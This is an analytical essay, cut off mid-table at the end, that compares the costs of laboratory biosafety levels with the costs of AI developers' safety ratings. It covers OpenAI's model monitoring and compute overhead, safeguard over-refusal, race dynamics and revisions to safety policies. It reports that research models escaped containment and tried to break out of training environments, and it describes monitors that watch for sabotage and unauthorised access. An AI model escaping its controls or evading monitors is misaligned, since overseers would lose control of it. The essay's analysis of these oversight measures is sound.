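Much of the delay comes from background checks, which are required largely by the US rules on select agents rather than by the biosafety level. Select agents are microbes and toxins on a federal list because they could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The list in Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, includes the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus but not *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, a standard example of a BSL-3 organism. Lowering the containment level for a listed microbe does not remove the background check, so the check gives a committee little reason to rate the work low. It does give the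 investigator a reason to choose an unlisted or milder organism.

The rules are stricter for Tier 1 agents, the listed agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Institutions holding them must assess the suitability of staff before granting access and continue to assess them afterwards. They also need three physical barriers and an intrusion detection system. A laboratory bears these expenses because it keeps the agents, even if the experiment is routine.

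### Working more slowly inside

Shurtleff and colleagues estimate that entering a BSL-4 laboratory takes at least 15 minutes without interruptions and leaving takes about 20, including a chemical shower for the suit. Entering and leaving twice a day would therefore take 70 minutes, or about 15% of an eight-hour day. Changing gloves and testing the suit for leaks adds another 15 to 30 minutes to an entry.

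The work is also slower. Scientists stay connected to an air hose, and they wear at least two pairs of gloves, which makes it difficult to cap hundreds of small tubes. The suit's face shield makes it hard to look into a microscope, so some laboratories attach a camera and view the image on a screen. Pathologists may be limited to three animal dissections in a session because tired hands cause accidents. Taking and processing blood from 24 to 30 monkeys takes four to six technicians a whole day.

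Getting samples out of containment also takes time. Most facilities leave animal tissue in formalin for at least 21 days before releasing it. Researchers who want to use a new way of killing the virus must first show that it works, in a test that can take a month and must be done in triplicate. But some standard chemicals inactivate a sample immediately, so researchers can do much of the genetic analysis in an ordinary laboratory. A project that needs live virus only briefly therefore loses less time than one built around infected animals.

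Moving from BSL-2 to BSL-3 probably causes much smaller delays than these. BSL-3 staff do not normally wear air-supplied suits, and George Washington University found that their daily practices are close to those at BSL-2. Changing clothes and moving materials in and out still take time.

### Did the select-agent rules make research less efficient?

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the effect of the select-agent rules on research. The United States had tightened its controls in 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. The researchers counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, then divided the counts by the research money awarded, using two funding databases. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover.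 Morse reports the results, and the last column of this table is calculated from them.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The *Klebsiella* figures suggest that research was becoming more expensive anyway. If that trend affected all three fields equally, the remaining increase would be about 3.7-fold for anthrax, which is still heavy, and a fairly modest 1.5-fold for Ebola.

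Morse argues that even this remainder cannot be blamed on the rules alone. The study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Laboratory animals and animal studies at BSL-3 and BSL-4 had become more expensive. A shift towards testing vaccines in monkeys, for example, would produce fewer papers per million dollars even without any new rules. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants, although the comparison with *Klebsiella* should remove some of that effect. Morse's objections are reasonable, though he was hardly a neutral critic. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the select-agent programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed its original framework.

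The surge in funding after 2001 is another possible explanation. Funding can grow faster than laboratories can train people and produce results, and *Klebsiella* research may not have had a comparable surge. Dias and colleagues found that many new scientists entered select-agent research and then left.

Interviews suggest that the rules had some effect. Casman told Grant that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls. But according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), scientists did not leave the field en masse and collaboration between American institutions did not suffer, contrary to expectations.

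The study is weaker evidence about biosafety levels because it compares research before and after a change in security law, not the same work at two levels of containment. It suggests that regulation can make research on dangerous microbes considerably more expensive, but it does not estimate the cost of moving a project from BSL-2 to BSL-3.

### Who pays

An investigator seldom pays for the laboratory building. The Coalition for the Life Sciences' *What scientists need to know about F&A ("indirect costs")* explains that NIH grants directly cover research expenses such as salaries and supplies. Institutions pay for buildings and major shared equipment as indirect costs, then recover part of that money from the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants*, an institution generally negotiates its indirect cost rate every two to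 four years, and federal agencies then generally apply that rate to all its grants. Moving one project to BSL-3 would therefore not immediately raise the institution's rate, but the investigator would still have to find money for any user fees.

The federal government also subsidises some suites. NIH paid to build 12 regional BSL-3 laboratories after 2002, but the original awards excluded operating costs, which the host institutions had to cover. NIH later began to help with those costs. HigherGov's *Limited Competition* (2022) records a plan to spend $20–30 million on the 12 laboratories in the 2023 financial year, and Duke University's received $2.8 million in 2024, according to NIH RePORTER's *Resources and Workforce Development for the Regional Biocontainment Laboratories*. In June 2026, NIAID (2026), the NIH institute for infectious diseases, forecast another programme of multi-year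 support for maintenance, operations and training. UTHSC runs one of these laboratories, which probably helps explain why its internal users pay only $5.29 a day more for BSL-3.

Subsidies push ratings up because they make K smaller for the investigator than for society. They do less to offset security costs and delay. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had to spend research money on required security upgrades. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports an official estimate that implementing the new rules would cost each affected institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

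For an investigator with cheap access to a BSL-3 suite, the lost time probably matters more than the fees. An institution without a suite faces a much larger cost, and its own biosafety committee decides whether the project needs one. If the committee requires BSL-3, the institution may have to pay for a renovation, rent space elsewhere, or give up the project and any grant attached to it.

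## What a higher safety level costs an AI developer

A laboratory usually needs a different room to move up a safety level. Raising an AI model's level requires no move, but it takes computing power and engineers' time, delays releases and makes the product less useful. OpenAI published some figures for Astra, the first model it rated Critical, but a security breach raised the company's costs at about the same time, so the two effects have to be separated.

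### The rating and the breach

The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came shortly before OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating. Astra played no part in the breach, but OpenAI mostly reports the costs of the two events together. K, the extra cost of the higher level, should include only the costs OpenAI would have avoided by rating Astra High.

The best-known cost is a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the breach was probably the main cause. On September 1, OpenAI said it had paused this training after the breach to harden its systems, and that the pause covered more than Astra. OpenAI had also slowed some work before the rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff said at a conference earlier that week that the company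 had slowed testing while it upgraded its security. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt at Critical. The rating may have lengthened a pause that would have happened anyway.

| Cost | Likelier cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Breach | It followed the breach and covered other models |
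| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools | Breach | It applies to any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High |
| Monitoring of all other internal use of Astra with tools | Rating | OpenAI added it on August 7, when it could not rule out Critical |
| Strictest isolation for Astra | Rating | OpenAI gives the possible Critical rating as the reason, though other cyber work must meet the same standard |
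| Largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 | Unclear | It waited for new requirements that drew on both events |
| Later release, limits on cyber functions | Rating | The framework demands adequate safeguards before release |

Constantin gives more evidence on the second row. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI would have had good reason to widen its monitoring even if Astra had never existed.

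OpenAI later paused training again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links that pause to a separate escape by a research model on September 20. This pause, too, resulted from an incident rather than from a safety rating.

### Computing power for monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

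OpenAI estimated in August that its safety monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce its output. The overhead as a share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of that computing is monitored, which the company's announcement did not say. If monitored work made up a quarter of the total, the overhead would be 5%. Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine" would be right only if OpenAI monitored everything it ran. The company said it would not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

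Monitoring customers' use of Astra is a separate cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checking the model for misbehaviour when it uses tools for customers, at "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. This could become the larger cost, since it grows with sales.

When chips are scarce, monitoring costs a developer more than electricity and hardware, because the chips that check a model's work can't serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. Siddiqui attributes this to customers' use of the model, not to monitoring.

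Anthropic's experience suggests that this kind of overhead can fall substantially. The filters in its ASL-3 safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an early version on 10,000 automatically written attempts to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to inference compute and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in the sample.

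*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A very light detector, which reads activity the model has already produced, screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic put the extra compute at about 1% and refusals of ordinary traffic at 0.05%. The system also held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers, so the reduction in compute does not seem to have come from weaker protection.

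OpenAI's 20% may not fall as far, because its monitoring already works in stages, starting with detectors that use little compute, and its task is harder. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous content in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an agent through a long series of actions to determine whether it has exceeded its instructions.

### Security engineering

OpenAI has not said how much its security work cost, but it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the breach, it stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. They also removed vulnerable shared services and rebuilt the network so that one compromised service would not be enough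 for a model to escape.

Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI also encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and tightened access to them. Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents, so OpenAI's own programmers had to wait for a better tool. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety research.

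Testing the safeguards was probably cheap by comparison. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, but even $4 million would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Developers should be able to reuse some of the engineering for the next model. For example, OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' work on the system it had built for internal use. But containment has to improve as models get better at breaking out. By October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing offline training environments and large-scale attempts by its strongest models to escape from them.

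### Delayed training and release

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. OpenAI had said on August 18 that the run was already on hold, so the delay lasted at least ten days. Smaller training runs and tests continued during that time, so the chips may not have been idle. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

The delay to Astra's release is harder to measure because OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model. The rating delayed the release by at most 27 days, the time between the August 7 announcement and the release. The delay was perhaps much shorter, since a model still under evaluation in early August might not have been ready for several weeks anyway. The held-back run was meant for future versions of Astra, so part of the delay will appear only in their release dates.

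### Restricted access for security work

To decide which software flaws need urgent repair, security staff often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw. They also attack their own organisation's systems (red-teaming). OpenAI's ordinary safeguards block most of this work, but its Daybreak Blue programme relaxes them for vetted defenders.

| Share of test tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
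|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Ordinary users lose most of Astra's value for these tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, is almost as restricted, so Astra's Critical rating seems to have added little to the limits on ordinary accounts. The rating mainly affected vetted defenders, who had to wait for Daybreak Blue while a small group of testers used Astra's advanced cyber functions. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5, nine weeks after Astra's release, according to its *Safety* news page.

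Making defenders wait for strong models could matter a good deal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders a "potentially temporary advantage" over attackers, which is a reason to give them access quickly. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The safeguards harm defenders by blocking tasks they need, but nobody seems to have counted the flaws that stayed open as a result, so the size of the harm is unknown.

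### Legitimate users wrongly blocked

OpenAI says Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, simply stops. Businesses that build automated products on Astra are therefore likely to suffer most from false alarms.

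There is some outside evidence on the effect on biologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which tested whether Astra's safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. OpenAI's own test of the model without its external filters found a smaller rise in wrongful refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

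The Critical rating applied only to cybersecurity, so it did not require stricter treatment of biology. Astra's safeguards became stricter for biology anyway, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to resist manipulation in both fields. A developer can therefore place a much heavier burden on users, or a lighter one, without changing the model's rating.

OpenAI deliberately uses filters to restrict help with biology work that could be useful to either a researcher or an attacker, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI can relax the restriction for vetted life-sciences organisations. Individuals can apply for the security programme, but the biology programme is only for organisations, so a scientist without an eligible employer may have no way to get the same help.

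Anthropic's refusal rates for its classifiers are not directly comparable with SecureBio's much higher rates, because Anthropic counted refusals across all ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. A safeguard that the average customer rarely notices can therefore still be a serious nuisance to a virologist. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were wrongly refused, about the same as in SecureBio's test of Astra.

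### Overhead or delay: a worked example

Suppose a product earns $1 billion a month. How much would a 20% monitoring overhead cost in a year, compared with delaying the release by a month?

The answer depends on how much of the revenue goes on running the model. Fortune (2025), relaying a report in The Information, put OpenAI's "compute margin" at 70% in October 2025. This is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, so that cost was about 30% of revenue. The example assumes that:

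- running the product costs 30% of revenue, or $300 million a month
- the developer monitors all of the product's use, at an overhead of 20%
- it can buy the extra computing power at the usual price
- a month's delay loses a month's sales for good, but saves the cost of serving them

The product costs $3.6 billion a year to run, so monitoring costs $720 million a year. The delay loses $1 billion in revenue but saves $300 million in computing, a net loss of $700 million. The two costs are almost equal in the first year, but monitoring costs more over time because the developer pays for it every year and for the delay only once.

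| Change to the assumptions | Monitoring, per year | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $720 million | $700 million |
| Developer monitors only a quarter of use | $180 million | $700 million |
| Overhead falls to 1% | $36 million | $700 million |
| An older model keeps 80% of the sales during the delay | $720 million | $140 million |
| Overhead falls to 1% and an older model keeps 80% of the sales | $36 million | $140 million |

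The fourth row is probably closer to Astra's situation than the first, because customers could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol while they waited. OpenAI has not said whether its overhead for customers' use is also 20%. If it is, the first year of monitoring would cost about five times as much as the delay in that row. With Anthropic's later overhead of about 1%, the delay would cost more than monitoring, even if an older model kept most of the sales.

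A shortage of chips would make monitoring far more expensive. If the developer cannot buy more computing power, a 20% overhead lets it serve only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the customers it could otherwise serve. If sales fall in proportion, it loses $2 billion in revenue a year, more than the $1 billion lost to the delay.

So monitoring is the larger cost until it becomes cheap enough for delay to overtake it. The example leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return, who would make delay more costly. It also leaves out engineers' time and the sales lost to wrongful refusals. Delay may also influence the rating more than its size suggests, because it falls in the weeks when managers are deciding on the level, while they can hope to reduce the cost of monitoring later.

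### How the costs differ from a laboratory's

A laboratory pays most of its containment costs before the first experiment. An AI developer also has some upfront costs, such as secure training environments, but its monitoring costs rise with every request the model handles.

The difference affects who feels the most pressure to choose a low rating. In the worked example, monitoring costs 6% of revenue whatever the product's size, which would reduce a healthy profit but seldom make a profitable product unprofitable. A university without a BSL-3 suite might have to give up the project, while a developer would more often release the model later or with fewer functions.

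A developer's costs can also fall faster than a laboratory's. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers dropped from 23.7% to about 1% within roughly a year, and a software improvement can spread to every copy of a model almost immediately. A laboratory cannot redesign its airflow so easily, and it has to meet a standard someone else wrote. Developers write their own standards, so they can save money by making a safeguard either more efficient or weaker. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened unless the developer publishes test results for the old and new versions, as Anthropic did.

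## How rivals and reputation affect the choice

A developer loses more from a month's delay if a rival uses that time to win over its customers. In the cutoff model, competition therefore mostly raises K, the extra cost of the higher level. Reputation affects both B, the benefit of a higher level, and S, the cost of exposure, so it can raise or lower a rating.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

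1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed number, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A large µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

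Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

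s = µ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Teams choose a lower safety level, s, when they have more rivals, because each team is then likely to lose, and its recklessness does no damage if it loses. A small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Knowledge lowers safety for a different reason. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking more risk. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts its own safety until the second team would have to take too great a risk to overtake it. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by e, which is almost zero in a close race.

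The table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. When enmity and µ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

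In the cutoff model, an organisation under-classifies partly because people outside it would suffer the harm. In the race model, the teams would suffer from a disaster too, but they cut safety anyway because each wants to beat its rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model ratings, but a developer can choose a lower level of safety, s, by giving its work a low rating, which removes the obligation to take precautions. Their race also happens only once and has a single prize. AI developers release new models every few months, and a late model still sells, so the pressure on an ordinary release is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The pressure would be stronger if developers believed that whoever first automated AI research would stay ahead permanently.

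### What Anthropic promises if its competitors are careful

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February 2026 as models that can compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
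| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is where the race model predicts the least safety. But Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current version it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

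Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

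Anthropic also explained in its announcement that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but might be unable to do the same at higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

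Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and so took on the burden of maintaining them without strong evidence to persuade its rivals to do the same.

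### OpenAI's clause

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

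The condition about overall risk is the weakest, because OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a developer can argue that a second adds little risk, and its rivals can then argue the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits how far it could follow a careless rival, but it could still end up well below its original standard.

Developers do not always put competition first. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra instead of loosening its requirements, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. But the Hugging Face breach had just given OpenAI other reasons to be careful, so the decision is only modest evidence that it would do the same without a recent breach.

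### The case for and against Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund draw the most direct link between competition and under-classification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for the research organisation GovAI, though the views are their own. They report that one justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy was that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

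A developer that can openly relax its safeguards has less need to understate its models' hazard ratings, so both Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's clause should make honest ratings easier. The drawback is weaker protection for the public at a given rating. Counting under-classified models would not reveal that loss, because every model could be rated correctly under a more lenient rule.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, then became more positive. They point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards than before and strengthens them if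 rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

They think keeping the old promise and then using the exception would have been worse than dropping the promise openly, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They also value the new Risk Reports, although Anthropic still largely judges itself.

Critics complain that many people understood the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Some of those people now doubt that it will keep its new commitments either. Williams and Freund sympathise, but they largely accept Anthropic's argument about competitors. They worry more that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A pause would also have shown the public that Anthropic took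 the danger seriously. A report that admits to a high risk while the model goes on sale would probably attract less attention.

The critics' point about timing is well supported. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before it reached the levels that would have been hardest to meet. Competitive pressure in this case changed the rule before it could distort a rating. A voluntary rule is a weak restraint if its author can rewrite it shortly before it becomes hard to meet, even if the reasons for rewriting it are sincere.

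As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues, who built the race model, suggest that teams coordinate through joint projects and agreements. OpenAI has called for collective action by the leading developers, combined with government intervention, to set the pace of AI development. Such agreements have already led to an antitrust suit, which the next section covers.

### Rivalry between laboratories

Scientists compete to publish first, and grants often depend on it. An investigator with a rival close behind has a reason to propose BSL-2 if BSL-3 means waiting months for space or training. The pressure is probably weaker than in the race model, because the runner-up's paper usually still has some value. The investigator would also be putting colleagues in danger, and most of the committee members who approve the level gain nothing if the investigator publishes first.

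A shortage of space can affect a whole institution, as it did when MRIGlobal moved some coronavirus work out of BSL-3. There is no sign that a rival laboratory influenced that decision.

Other evidence concerns what laboratories disclose. *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide* lists fear of reprisal from a competitor among the reasons institutions keep incident data private. In a survey of biosafety officers, described below, many named loss of funding as a reason workers might not report accidents. Showing that rivalry lowers biosafety levels would require comparing the levels committees choose in fields with many competitors and in fields with few, and neither source does this. This evidence is thin, and the effect of rivalry on biosafety levels is mostly an inference from the incentives.

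### When a high rating alarms people and when it sells

A BSL-3 laboratory may worry its neighbours, and NIH's draft policy would require public reports of more kinds of incident at BSL-3 than at BSL-2. An institution that cares about its image therefore has a reason to prefer the lower level, even if the work is equally safe at both. However, a BSL-3 suite can bring in user fees and federal support, and it allows an institution to compete for work that others cannot do.

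A high hazard rating can help sell an AI model, a commercial effect that biosafety levels mostly lack. Hardly anyone wants a virus because it is more lethal, but customers often want the same ability that makes a model dangerous. Criminals and security companies can both infer from a Critical rating for cyber capability that the model is highly capable, so the rating advertises the model, though it may put off some cautious customers.

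Astra's Critical rating evidently did not deter enough customers to matter, since OpenAI had to turn some new subscribers away. It is harder to tell whether the rating attracted any customers, because many people probably wanted Astra for ordinary work.

If publicity is worth enough, B could exceed K, and a developer would then gain from giving even a harmless model a high rating. But a developer that follows its own rules has to pay for monitoring and turn away some users after assigning a high rating, which makes exaggeration expensive. Hinting at danger without assigning a rating is much cheaper.

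### Was Mythos too dangerous, or good publicity?

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber work, and people argued over whether its warnings about the model were really marketing. The suspicion was reasonable on its face, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for general release is also calling it extremely powerful, and people without access cannot check. OpenAI faced similar accusations in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse.

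When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

The restriction is some evidence for Anthropic's side, because a company interested only in attention could have issued the warning and still sold the model to everyone. It isn't decisive, because early access for a few organisations can also build demand, and a developer short of chips gives up less by limiting its customers. Even if Anthropic welcomed the publicity, that would not mean it had over-classified the model, since a true warning is also good advertising. Whether it over-classified the model depends on what the model can do, and the best evidence would come from outside testers who gain nothing from either answer.

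### What biosafety officers said about reporting accidents

Reputation can deter an organisation from under-classifying only if outsiders find out. They might learn of it through an accident at BSL-2 with a microbe that belonged at BSL-3. In *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim asked biosafety officers what happens to accident reports and why workers might not file them.

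Manheim sent the survey to the mailing list of ABSA International, a biosafety association, in January 2020. Its 19 main questions covered the officers' laboratories, how they recorded incidents, who received the reports, and what encouraged or discouraged reporting. The results include answers from 60 officers, of whom 59 were responsible for at least one BSL-2 laboratory and 41 for at least one BSL-3 laboratory.

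| Finding | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| Their laboratories require workers to report exposure to at least some microbes | 97% |
| Reports do not usually leave the institution | 63% |
| Workers understand that reporting matters for their own safety | 82% |
| Workers have significant reasons not to report | 82% |
| Legal penalties give workers a reason to report | 25% |

Of the 49 officers who saw reasons not to report, 29 named loss of funding, 25 loss of a job, 25 the difficulty of reporting, and 24 social pressure. One officer guessed that far fewer than 5% of near misses were reported at their institution, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous microbes.

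Officers with BSL-3 laboratories sent reports to the authorities more often than those without, though such reports were still uncommon. Of the 41 officers with these laboratories, 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. Of the 19 without, only 3 sent reports to a national or occupational health agency, and none to a state or local one. In the cutoff model, this makes d, the chance of exposure, small for work at BSL-2, where under-classified projects would be.

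The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Manheim estimated the response rate at about 9%, and nearly all the officers who gave a country were in the United States. Officers at careless institutions were probably less likely to answer. Nobody reported having a BSL-4 laboratory, possibly because such sites are few and easy to identify. The figures on outside reporting may also be too low, since some officers may have forgotten serious accidents that they report through other channels. The officers were also describing other people's motives, so they could be wrong about what laboratory workers fear.

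According to Relias Media, an outside panel that reviewed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that a "significant percentage" of staff feared consequences for themselves or the agency if they reported exposures. Some staff who worked with select agents feared trouble with regulators.

Manheim did not ask how committees choose biosafety levels, so the survey cannot show that the same fears lower ratings. The fears could instead raise ratings, since an investigator who is afraid of an accident at BSL-2 might ask for BSL-3 to make one less likely. Investigators have less reason to do so if they expect any accident to stay private.

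## How penalties and liability push ratings up or down

Penalties for rating dangerous work too low push ratings up by raising S, the cost of exposure. Bans and duties that apply only to highly rated work raise K, the extra cost of the higher level, so they push ratings down. US rules on dangerous biology now do both, with a lot of money at stake on each side. The AI laws passed so far carry smaller penalties relative to the cost of safeguards, and the American ones mostly punish developers for breaking their own promises.

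### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily. Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" research of this kind and to write a permanent policy within 120 days. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than 14 months after the order. It bars federal funding for such work. Whether work is banned is a separate question from its biosafety level, and better containment alone does not make banned work eligible for funding.

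The policy classes research as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The executive order had covered only research that seeks or achieves such an outcome. The policy also has a middle category, potentially dangerous research, for work that experts would expect to produce one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood".

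| Investigator's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Neither | Ordinary grant review, with a chance of a later audit |
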